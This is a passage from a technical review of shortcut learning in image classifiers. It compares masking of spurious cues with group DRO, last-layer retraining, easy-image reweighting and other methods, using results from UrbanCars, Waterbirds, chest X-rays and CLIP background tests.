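Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a dataset with this structure, called UrbanCars, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car on an urban or rural background, with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to its right. The network has to tell urban cars, such as saloons and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In training, the background and the second object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both are misleading in only 0.25% of the images, or about 20 of the 8,000 listed in the paper's supplement.

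An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on images with the same mix of cues as in training. The table shows how many percentage points each network's accuracy fell from its own score on that mix when one or both cues were misleading.

| Training method | Background misleading | Second object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Cutout | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
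| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| EIIL, after one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, after two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, second-object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

GroupDRO gives more weight to the combinations of class and cue on which the network does worst, so it needs labels for the cue. With background labels, it reduced the loss from misleading backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from misleading second objects. With labels for the second object, the reverse happened. In both cases the network did better than an ordinary one when both cues were misleading. This matches the pattern in the log-odds table, so lost support could explain much of it. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, instead made errors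 more common when both cues were misleading, which suggests that the network came to rely more on the background.

EIIL uses a briefly trained network instead of cue labels to guess which images contain a misleading cue, and its guesses depend on when that training stops. After one epoch, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of balanced images and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Stopping early therefore mainly finds misleading backgrounds, while stopping later is better for finding misleading second objects.

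Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image on top of shared features. For UrbanCars, the alterations swap backgrounds or second objects between classes. Another classifier estimates which alteration a test image resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. The method reduced all three losses, but researchers have to know the types of cue in advance. None of the methods in the table hides a whole cue in every training image, so the experiment shows substitution between cues but doesn't measure how often masking causes it.

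The researchers also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it labelled many unrelated objects as cartons. They then retrained the final layer on images with altered textures or backgrounds. Both kinds of retraining reduced reliance on the altered cue, but the watermark then raised accuracy on real cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before. This is weak evidence that the network replaced one shortcut with another, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference amounts to three cartons, and the watermark's effect on overall accuracy hardly changed.

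### The strength of the diagnostic cue

Alavi tested the prediction with pictures of birds in which the background matched the correct label 95% of the time and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. In some training runs, Alavi randomised the background, the watermark or both in every image. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with randomised backgrounds, 85.8% with randomised watermarks and 98.2% with both.

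These side effects were small because the pretrained network could recognise the birds well. The effect was much larger when Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small images, where it could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone. Each image had four added cues, including a coloured tint and a border. When one cue was misleading, randomising another that had been right lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. In a version with eight added cues, randomising four did not lead the network to ignore the other four, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only those other four were misleading.

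Faulty edits can also push a network towards a remaining shortcut. In the bird experiment, Alavi randomised only the backgrounds and let 5% of the edits replace the bird with one from the other class without changing the label. Accuracy on the worst combination fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In the faulty images, the bird contradicted the label, while the watermark still predicted it. A mask that accidentally hides the whole bird should do less harm, since the image then contains no bird rather than a wrong one, but it also leaves the watermark as the best evidence.

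### Degrading an image without changing what predicts the label

Researchers might try to weaken a shortcut by degrading the whole image instead of masking one cue. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested whether this helps when a texture still predicts the label. They overlaid one of ten textures on photographs from CIFAR-10's ten classes and varied *p*, the share of images in which the texture matched the class. This is the texture's predictivity. The information it carries about the class, in bits, is

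log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*) / (*K* − 1))

where *K* is the number of classes. With ten classes, the texture carries no information when *p* is 10%, 1.72 bits when *p* is 75%, and the full 3.32 bits when it is always right.

In the first experiment on these photographs, the researchers kept seven image representations fixed, including DINOv2 and raw pixels, and trained only a simple classifier on each. The table gives average results.

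| Texture in training | Matched test | Conflict test | Conflict answers that follow texture | Texture removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 10% of the time | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| Right 75% of the time | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| Always right | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |
| Always right, image degraded | 83.6% | 5.6% | 77.3% | 12.9% |

Degradation did not reduce the shortcut. Conflict accuracy was 5.6%, compared with 56.9% when the texture was uninformative. It was even lower than with clear images in which the texture was always right. A rule based on texture still worked on the degraded images, while the objects had become harder to recognise. A mismatch between degraded training images and clearer test images may also have lowered the scores.

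Weaker training overall does not fully explain the poor conflict accuracy. A vision transformer scored 89.4% on matched images when the texture was right half the time, and 89.1% when the images were degraded and the texture was always right. On conflict images, it scored 72.5% and 3.7%, respectively. The three undegraded conditions ranked the same with fainter and stronger textures, and in tests on handwritten digits. In the digit tests, an uninformative texture helped networks more when their fixed features preserved more shape information.

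These results concern simple classifiers built on fixed features. Park and colleagues also trained two whole networks, a small CNN and a ResNet-18, in two stages. In the first stage, they varied how often the texture indicated the correct label. When the texture was uninformative, the networks averaged 30.5% on the conflict test, compared with 8.8% when it was right 75% of the time. The second stage used images in which the texture strongly predicted the label. After one epoch on these images, the networks that had started with uninformative textures scored 4.7%, and 82.7% of their answers followed the texture. After 48 epochs, all the networks followed the texture every time.

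Early training had a more lasting effect in simpler tasks. In a test with four shapes and four textures, a small CNN that first saw random textures later scored 81.2% on conflict images, compared with 5.6% after ordinary training. With digits, a small CNN scored 63.3% after one epoch of biased training if the texture had indicated the correct digit only 25% of the time at first. Gradient starvation could explain the difference if these networks already classified most images by shape. The networks trained on photographs still made many errors on conflict images after the first stage, so using the texture could improve their training predictions much more.

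Park and colleagues used artificial textures and didn't test a network trained first on masked photographs and then on unmasked ones. But the second stage shows why that order is risky, since a network that has learned to do without a cue can learn to use it again as soon as the cue predicts the label.

### Hiding a cue and breaking its correlation

Masking hides a cue, while randomizing a texture or background breaks its correlation with the label. The earlier linear model shows why their effects differ. Training changes a cue's weight in proportion to the average product of the cue's amplitude *a*, its agreement with the label (+1 or −1) and the error signal.

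Suppose a network has learned only the background, which was right 95% of the time and contributes 2.94 to the log-odds. The error signal is 0.05 when the background is right and 0.95 when it is wrong. Four changes to the training images have these effects:

- If every image hides the background, *a* is zero and the weight doesn't change.
- If the background is random, the average of the other factors is ½ × 0.05 − ½ × 0.95 = −0.45. The weight therefore shrinks, and continues to shrink until it reaches zero.
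- If the background stays as it was, the average is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, so the weight doesn't change.
- If degradation halves the amplitude but the background is still right 95% of the time, its contribution first falls to 1.47. Training then doubles the weight, which brings the contribution back to 2.94.

Hiding a cue prevents a network from learning to use it, but doesn't make the network unlearn a response it already has. This matters because most image networks start from pretrained weights. Deep networks share weights between cues, so training with one cue hidden can still change a network's response to it, but nothing in the training images directly corrects that response. In *Noise or Signal*, for example, random backgrounds still misled the network trained on images with black backgrounds.

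Masking only some of the images gives even less protection, which may be why a network could still identify the cows in AerialCattle2017 from their surroundings.

Reducing the background's weight to zero doesn't prevent the network from relying on the background again later. If the background becomes fully predictive again and the network has learned no other cue, the error signal is ½ and the weight grows as fast as it did at the start of training. This fits the rapid return to texture in Park and colleagues' experiment.

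Edits must change the cue to break a correlation. On the standard Waterbirds test, Alavi raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.1% to 94.0% with exact background replacements, but only to 80.0% with edits from a generative model. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but in the datasets where Alavi could measure this, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background to the other type.

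Replacing backgrounds with random or black ones would not make a second cue, such as a watermark, less predictive, so a network could still use it as a shortcut. Researchers have to find the remaining cues separately, which is particularly difficult in medical images.

### Medical images with the organ covered

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers drew X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from different collections. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could recognise the collection when the lungs were covered. They resized each image so its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square up to 300 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet, an early CNN, to identify which of four collections each image came from.

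The AUC was at least 0.92 for every pair of collections, and it stayed above that level after the researchers equalised the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions. A network trained on a mixture of these collections could therefore appear to diagnose COVID-19 by recognising the source of the image.

Maguolo and Nanni next held out each of the three other collections in turn for testing, and trained AlexNet to separate the COVID-19 collection from the remaining two. With the lungs still covered, AUC was 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the held-out collections and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the third, which contained X-rays of children (guessing gives 0.5). The network had used the edges of the images to recognize familiar collections rather than to detect the disease.

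Skin photographs raise the same concern. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto and colleagues removed the lesion and other information from skin lesion images step by step, and networks could still classify what remained. But like other cue-alone tests, this test doesn't show whether a network trained on full images uses the remaining pixels.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) examined both questions in *Mask of truth*. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained some networks on full images and others on images with the lungs removed or with only the lungs kept. In both kinds of masked image, the mask followed either the lungs' outline or a rectangle around them.

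AUC was at least 0.74 for every condition even when the researchers removed the whole rectangle in training and testing. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored between 0.60 and 0.77. The networks trained on full images also did better when the researchers removed the lungs along their outline than when they showed only the lungs, so training on masked images does not fully explain the networks' reliance on pixels outside the lungs.

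Some of the pixels outside the lungs are diagnostic. They can show an enlarged heart, which lies between the lungs, or fluid just outside the lung mask. The mask's outline can also give information about the lungs. A rectangular mask hides the outline and much of the nearby tissue, so the remaining accuracy is more suspicious. A radiology resident found only 2 of 35 instances of the conditions in images with the lungs removed. This result makes it less likely that all of the network's evidence was medical, although a network might detect real signs of disease that a doctor misses.

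Sourget and colleagues tested whether these cues worked elsewhere, using full X-rays from another dataset. Networks trained without the lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, depending on the medical condition, and those trained on full images had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72. Training on only the lungs did not reliably help. With the precise mask, it raised AUC from 0.56 to 0.60 for a collapsed lung but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.53 for effusion. These figures don't isolate the effect of removing a shortcut, because the masks may also have removed relevant tissue and the networks trained on masked images had no training on full X-rays.

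Results for photographs of the eye at first looked much better. Doctors diagnose glaucoma by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and comparing the disc with the cup at its centre. A network scored 0.68 with the full photograph, 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.44 when a rectangle covered the disc. Researchers would expect this pattern if the network used the right evidence.

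The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in the images with glaucoma. The AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0. The network had apparently learned to classify images by the size of the visible area, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Masking everything else had limited the network to the correct region, but it could still use the wrong property of that region.

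### Removing a cue inside the network

Masking usually removes a cue before an image enters the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied the effect of removing it partway through the network. They kept the weights of trained networks fixed and chose images in which removing a background or second object lowered the score for the predicted class. For each image, they ran the network once on the original and once on a copy without the cue. They then repeated the original run, but at one layer they replaced the activity at the cue's position with activity from the run without the cue, and let the remaining layers process the result.

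They call the share of the cue's effect that this replacement removes its withdrawability:

*W* = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 5.0 with water in the background and 2.0 without it, a difference of 3.0. If replacing the water's activity at an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, the replacement removes 2.7 of that difference, so *W* = 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 4.7, *W* is 0.1. By the late layer, information about the water has spread to other positions, and the network still uses it after the activity at the original position is replaced.

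A second measure, locality, gives the share of the difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's original position. In 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, locality fell before withdrawability did. So at some stage the cue's information has begun to spread, but the researchers can still remove most of its effect at the original position. In 86% to 93% of cases, withdrawability later fell below a chosen threshold and stayed there for several layers, which Wang and Lu call evidence lock-in. The median case reached it between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

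This result helps to explain why late masking worked less well than early masking in the bird experiments. If researchers mask the cue in the input image, the network cannot use or spread it.

Wang and Lu use these measurements to train a correction called Evidence Reset. For each training image, they find the layer before lock-in with the highest value of (1 − locality) × *W*. A layer with a locality of 0.4 and a withdrawability of 0.9 scores 0.54, while an earlier layer with values of 0.9 and 1.0 scores only 0.10. A small network learns to choose this layer, or to make no correction. Another learns to reconstruct the activity at the cue's position from the surrounding activity. The training loss has four parts, which reward:

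- choosing the right layer
- reconstructing the activity from the run without the cue
- matching the final prediction from that run
- giving the correct label

The original classifier's weights stay fixed. In use, the method needs a mask that marks the cue, but not a second image without it.

Averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Correcting every image at the best single layer gave 91.4% and 73.9%, so choosing a layer for each image accounts for only a small part of the gain.

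Wang and Lu also measured how close the corrected prediction came to the one without the cue, on a scale where 0 means the two are the same and an uncorrected network should score 1. Evidence Reset scored 0.14 on Waterbirds and 0.17 on UrbanCars. The ordinary networks scored 0.89 and 0.92 instead of 1, which the stated definition doesn't explain, so the accuracy figures are easier to interpret than this measure. The main UrbanCars results also don't separate errors caused by the background from errors caused by the second object, so they can't show whether correcting for one cue exposed the other.

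### Signs of substitution

The score for the worst combination of cues can improve while the score for another combination gets worse, as the GroupDRO results on UrbanCars show. Researchers therefore need to test each suspected cue separately and in combination. Four cues that can each be right or wrong produce 16 combinations.

When masking the background makes a misleading second object more harmful, researchers can check the cause by changing only that object, before and after masking, and comparing how much the network's score changes. In the log-odds example, replacing a helpful second object with a misleading one lowers the score by 5.89 in both cases, so the extra errors come from losing the background's support for the correct answer. A larger drop after masking would mean that the network had come to rely more on the second object.

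Measuring changes in the score as well as the answer is important. When several shortcuts agree, altering one may not change the answer because the others outweigh it. In the experiment with eight added cues, a test that counted changed answers found no shortcut in three of Alavi's five runs, while a test that measured changes in the score found all eight.

High accuracy can be a sign that a network is still using a shortcut after one has been masked. The cats and dogs in Alavi's images supported about 73% accuracy, but an ordinary network scored 99.2% on matched images. If it still scored close to 99% after researchers masked one cue, it would have to be using another. This check requires an estimate of how well the diagnostic evidence works alone, which is easier to get when researchers plant the cues than when they use ordinary photographs.

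Researchers can also cover the diagnostic evidence. Accuracy should then fall to chance, as it did when Tomar and colleagues painted out the cell nuclei. If it doesn't, either the mask has missed some diagnostic evidence or the network is using a shortcut. It can be hard to tell which, as it was with the chest X-rays.

All these tests depend on someone having identified the relevant cues or regions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that avoiding a known shortcut does not show that a model uses meaningful features, since it may have moved to an unknown one. Images from a new hospital or location change many cues at once, including ones nobody has listed, so improvement on both these images and conflict tests is stronger evidence than improvement on either alone. The tests also have to be repeated after any further training, because one epoch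 was enough to bring back the texture shortcut in Park and colleagues' photographs.

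## Do other training methods or larger models make masking unnecessary?

To mask a cue, researchers must know which cue misleads the network and where it appears in each image. Other training methods leave the images intact but require something else in advance.

| Method | What researchers need | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The cue's location in each image | The cue shares its pixels with diagnostic evidence |
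| Group DRO | A cue label for each training image | The training images contain no exceptions |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set of images in which the cue doesn't predict the label | The network never learned the diagnostic cue |
| Weighting by a small network | A network too simple to learn the diagnostic cue | The diagnostic cue is simple too |
| Supplying the shortcut | A separate module that carries the cue | Nobody knows the cue |

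### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare kind of image has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, divides the training images into groups, usually one for each combination of class and cue. It then minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

min over θ of max over *g* of 𝔼[ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) | *g*]

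Here θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the loss on an image *x* with label *y*, and 𝔼 is the average over the images in group *g*.

In the worked example, the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and the shape 90%. If the loss is the error rate, the background rule has a loss of 0.05 and the shape rule has a loss of 0.10.

| Rule | Background matches | Background misleads | Average error | Worst group's error |
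|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Follow the shape | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Group DRO favors networks that classify by shape, whereas ordinary training favors ones that classify by background. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and multiplies it by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, a step size of 0.5 changes their shares of the total weight to 28% and 72%. The next update of the network then depends mostly on the group with the higher loss.

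Group DRO stops working once the network has memorised the training set. The ordinary Waterbirds network labelled all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so no group had a high loss for it to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with strong regularisation or stopped training early.

Group DRO also needs exceptions to the correlation between cue and class. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, the group of waterbirds on land is empty and has no loss to minimise, but masking the water would still work. Two classes and eight cues that can each be right or wrong make 512 groups, many of them probably empty. Unlike masking, group DRO doesn't need to separate a cue from the object's pixels, so it could handle the stain on a cell nucleus.

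Group DRO minimizes the loss in the worst training group, but a low loss there guarantees little about a condition that no group represents. *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (Riaz and Smeaton, 2025) compared training methods on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On an unseen target distribution, group DRO scored 73% and ordinary training scored 78%.

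### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed Deep Feature Reweighting, which takes an ordinarily trained network and retrains only its last layer, the one that combines the network's features into a decision. The retraining uses a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

In a balanced set, the background predicts the correct class half the time, so its contribution to the log-odds falls from 2.94 to ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The shape still contributes 2.20, so an ideal learner would follow the shape, and its accuracy on conflict images would rise from 0% to 90%.

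Only this small set needs cue labels. The original Waterbirds training set could supply 56 images for each of the four groups, or 224 in all. New images would be better, because the network has already memorised the 56 images of waterbirds on land and may classify them by features that don't work on other images.

The method assumes that the network has already learned the diagnostic cue. In *NearID*, for example, a frozen SigLIP2 had learned enough for a small added module to succeed. But the images used for retraining matter too. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares a model's accuracy on images with little of a spurious cue with the accuracy predicted from its results on images with a lot of the cue. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, did noticeably worse on this measure after researchers trained a new last layer on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

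### Flagging images that look too easy

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require someone to identify the cue first. In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023), Dagaev, Roads and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement. They reason that a hard recognition problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so if a very simple network can classify an image, it has probably used a shortcut.

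They first train a small network with a single convolutional layer. If this network gives image *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of belonging to its correct class, the image receives the weight

*w*ᵢ = 1 − *p*ᵢ

They then train a large network, multiply each image's loss by its weight, and divide by the sum of the weights in the batch. Suppose the small network gives the four images in a batch probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.50. The weights are 0.01, 0.02, 0.40 and 0.50, so the two easy images together have only about 3% of the total weight in the large network's loss.

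The worked example shows why this can break a correlation. Suppose the small network has learned only the background and gives the class it indicates a probability of 95%. Images with a matching background make up 95% of the set and get a weight of 0.05, while the exceptions make up 5% and get a weight of 0.95. Each group has a total weight of 0.0475, so the background no longer predicts the label in the weighted images, but the shape is still right 90% of the time.

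However, the weights cancel whatever the small network has learned. If it had learned the shape as well, and its probabilities were accurate, the weighted images would contain no usable evidence from either cue. The small network must therefore learn the shortcut but not the diagnostic cue, and researchers have to guess the right size. The guess is especially risky where a simple cue is diagnostic, as texture often is in satellite images.

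Dagaev and colleagues tested the method on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. In 30% of the training images, they added a horizontal three-pixel line to the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. In a separate experiment, the shortcut was a faint noise pattern across the whole image. They then evaluated the large network, a ResNet-56, on a matched test, a conflict test with the two shortcuts swapped, and a test on the original images without shortcuts.

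After ordinary training, accuracy was very high on the matched test and low on the conflict test. With the small network's weights, it was similarly high on all three tests, though slightly lower than before on the matched test. The gain was generally larger for pairs of classes that were harder to tell apart, perhaps because the small network could learn some real differences between an easy pair such as frogs and ships.

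The researchers also computed weights from a network as large as the one they wanted to train. These weights helped less on the conflict test and lowered accuracy on the other two tests. A simple classifier was 91.5% accurate at identifying which images contained the line when it used the weights computed from the small network. It was 70.0% accurate when it used those from the large network, the same as if it had always answered that there was no line.

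These conditions favour the method, because 70% of the training images contained no shortcut and the large network could learn about the objects from them. If the cue were present and correct in every image, the small network might give all of them the same low weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights would then give them equal influence, so the weighting would have no effect.

A high score from a small network can also be a sign of a shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues trained two networks on digits whose colour indicated the class. A one-layer model scored 97.0% on new coloured digits and a ResNet-56 scored 99.9%, but on ordinary digits they scored 61.7% and 38.4%. In a second example, each of 200 classes of photographs had its own painted texture. The small network scored 70.1% and the large one 88.0%, but both fell below 1% on ordinary photographs. Such a score from a small network doesn't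 prove that there is a shortcut, though, since some tasks are easy. The one-layer model reached 90.8% when trained and tested on ordinary digits.

### Supplying the shortcut during training

Goyal, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts*, supplied the unwanted cue during training instead of masking it. They fed it through a separate module, so that the part they wanted to keep would not need to learn it, and removed the module afterwards.

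Their task was to generate images rather than recognise them. An adapter is a small network that steers a large image generator, here to make its pictures show a particular person. Researchers usually train the adapter by giving it a photograph and having the generator reproduce that photograph. The adapter can do this best by passing on everything in the picture, including the pose and facial expression. Later, when someone asks for a picture of the same person snarling, the generator may copy the smile from the photograph.

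If *X* is the photograph, *A* the adapter, *G* the generator and *L* the loss, ordinary training minimises the average of

*L*(*G*(*A*(*X*)), *X*)

Goyal and colleagues add a frozen module *S* that receives the unwanted attributes *C*:

*L*(*G*(*A*(*X*), *S*(*C*)), *X*)

In one version, *S* was a ControlNet, a module that controls the pose and expression the generator draws. In another, it was a small set of additional weights that had already learned the general style of the training photographs. After training, the generator ran with only the adapter.

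The table compares the same adapter with and without this change. For pose and expression, the reference is an image that reflects the generator's own response to the prompt.

| Training of the face adapter | Error in head pose | Similarity of expression | Similarity of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1° | 0.347 | 0.715 |
| Style module supplied | 13.3° | 0.458 | 0.671 |
| Pose and expression supplied | 12.7° | 0.580 | 0.712 |

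Supplying pose and expression made the adapter follow the prompt better and hardly changed how well it preserved the face. The style module lowered identity similarity somewhat. With whole bodies as input, supplying the pose reduced the average error in body-point position from 167 to 138 pixels.

This is useful for attributes that a mask can't isolate. Goyal and colleagues note that masking can remove a background but not a pose, which affects the appearance of the whole body. Viewpoint causes the same problem in recognition.

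It is unclear whether the method would work for a classifier. In the linear model, suppose a fixed module already adds the background's full 2.94 to the log-odds. Training then brings the network's own background weight to zero and the shape's contribution to 2.20, so removing the module would leave a classifier that uses only the shape. But the module also causes gradient starvation. With a background that is right 95% of the time, the shape's initial gradient is only 19% of what it would be without the module, and with a perfect background it is zero. This problem is smaller in image generation because a pose doesn't reveal whose face to draw. Goyal and colleagues tested only one fairly simple type of adapter, and they didn't test it on a recognition task.

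### Does the architecture matter?

If some networks were much less prone to shortcuts, choosing one might be easier than masking. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared fully connected networks, CNNs and vision transformers on four sets of small images, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They put a 4 × 4 pixel white square in every training image, at a position that depended on the class, and measured how much accuracy fell on test images without the square.

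All three types of model scored almost perfectly with the square and much worse without it. The transformers lost the most accuracy and the CNNs the least. Longer training and a higher learning rate both increased the models' reliance on the square.

The ranking partly reflects the choice of cue. The square looked the same for every class, so only its position was informative. Position is harder for a CNN to use, as in the example with stars and moons, so a coloured square might have produced a different order. The ranking also comes from a cue-removed test, not a conflict test.

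In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), a transformer performed best in a test of one natural background. Adding noise to the background of loggerhead turtle photographs lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points for a ResNet-50, 35 for EfficientNet-B7 (another CNN), 54 for a CLIP transformer and 31 for an ordinary vision transformer. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 65 photographs, and noise can disrupt a network for reasons other than the lost background. Still, the example shows that the ranking of models can easily change.

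Differences between classes are more consistent across models. *Spuriosity Rankings* measures how much each class's accuracy falls in 89 models when a spurious cue is weak or absent. These gaps had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of diverse models, so a class with a large gap in one model tends to have a large gap in others. Changing the architecture therefore doesn't remove the need to find out which classes in a dataset have a misleading cue.

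### Pre-training on randomly hidden patches

Some transformers, including the BEIT model that Riaz and Smeaton studied, first train without labels by learning to predict the hidden parts of images in which random patches are masked. This has little in common with masking a chosen cue, because it rarely hides the whole cue. If water fills ten patches of an image and each patch has a 40% chance of being hidden, all the water disappears in only about 0.01% of cases. The task may even encourage the network to learn which objects and backgrounds go together, since visible water helps to predict a hidden duck.

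BEIT did better than three other transformers on unusual images. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes, it scored 47.6%, compared with 35.4% for the next best model, ViT. The models differed in other ways, so we can't conclude that hiding patches during training was the reason.

Riaz and Smeaton then trained BEIT further on PACS and covered parts of the objects in the test images with grids of squares. The table gives accuracy for three nominal levels of coverage. Without a grid, the model scored 94.0%.

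| Grid | 25% covered | 50% covered | 75% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the object, large squares | 90.1% | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| On the object, medium squares | 83.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| On the object, small squares | 63.0% | 41.0% | 51.8% |
| Past the object's outline, medium squares | 57.0% | 28.0% | 25.3% |

In the abstract, 94% is BEIT's accuracy despite significant occlusion, but in the results it is the score on uncovered images. Those images came from the same four styles as the training images, so the 94% is not an out-of-distribution score and is not comparable with other methods' scores on an unseen distribution, such as group DRO's 73%.

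Riaz and Smeaton attribute the low scores in the last row to the disruption of the object's shape. That is plausible, and it also affects how to interpret the other rows, because a grid that stops exactly at the outline may itself have preserved the shape. None of these tests included a background or other non-diagnostic cue that pointed to a wrong class. They measure how well a model tolerates missing pixels, and a model can do this well while still using a shortcut.

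### Backgrounds in large pre-trained models

Large models learn from far more varied pictures than the networks in most masking experiments, which might make backgrounds less misleading. Early results were mixed. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reported that OpenAI's original CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, compared with 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, yet the background affected it more than it affected CLIPpy, a modified version trained on 12 million.

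CounterAnimal, a 2024 benchmark, split natural photographs of 45 animal classes into an easy set and a hard set. The hard set was meant to show animals against unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* found that one version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background appeared to cause only 6.2% of the errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. Most errors in the benchmark were confusions between similar animals.

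The researchers assigned these causes by grouping similar patches of an image and blocking the model's attention to one group at a time. They considered a group more important the more that blocking it lowered the match between the image and the predicted label. They then checked whether the important groups overlapped more with the animal or with its surroundings.

They also built a benchmark, COVAR, to separate the effect of the background from the effects of other changes. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background, then varied each picture's viewpoint, size, rotation and other properties, producing 396,000 images. On the new backgrounds, the same version of CLIP lost 23.8 points of accuracy on average, but the loss ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

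*Concept Regions Matter* tested 18 versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar family of encoders, and concluded that size alone doesn't remove the reliance on backgrounds. It reports the share of each model's errors caused by the background. This share can stay the same while the number of errors falls, so the table shows the share multiplied by the error rate, which is the percentage of all images that the model gets wrong because of the background. The number after the slash in a model's name is the patch width in pixels.

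| Training data | Encoder | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background errors, new backgrounds | Background errors, resized objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 7.3% | 29.8% |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 7.5% | 25.4% |
| OpenAI | ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 7.4% | 21.6% |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-B/32 | 55.8% | 10.4% | 38.4% |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-B/16 | 55.7% | 6.3% | 22.2% |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-L/14 | 62.2% | 5.9% | 20.4% |
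| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 6.8% | 24.8% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 6.5% | 23.3% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 6.8% | 21.7% |

With the same training data and similar patches, larger encoders made fewer errors overall but about as many background errors when the object was its usual size. When the researchers changed the object's size, background errors were much more common, and larger encoders made somewhat fewer of them. This agrees with *From What to How* (2025), in which larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at distinguishing images of a class from distractors that shared only a spurious cue with it.

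Smaller patches seem to help too, but less reliably than *Concept Regions Matter* suggests. Reducing patch size from 32 to 16 pixels cut background errors considerably for the encoders trained on DataComp-1B, but made no difference for OpenAI's encoders on objects of the usual size. The figures for resized objects also need some caution, because a small object covers few patches, so an inaccurate map of the model's attention will overlap mostly with the background.

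Masking can still help encoders such as SigLIP at test time. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* describes OCCAM, a method that needs no further training. It divides an image into objects with a segmentation model, puts each object on a grey background and classifies the one most likely to be the subject. On synthetic images of objects against misleading backgrounds, SigLIP with these masks scored 78.5%. LLaVA 1.5, an older model that answers questions about pictures, scored 73.3% on the full images.

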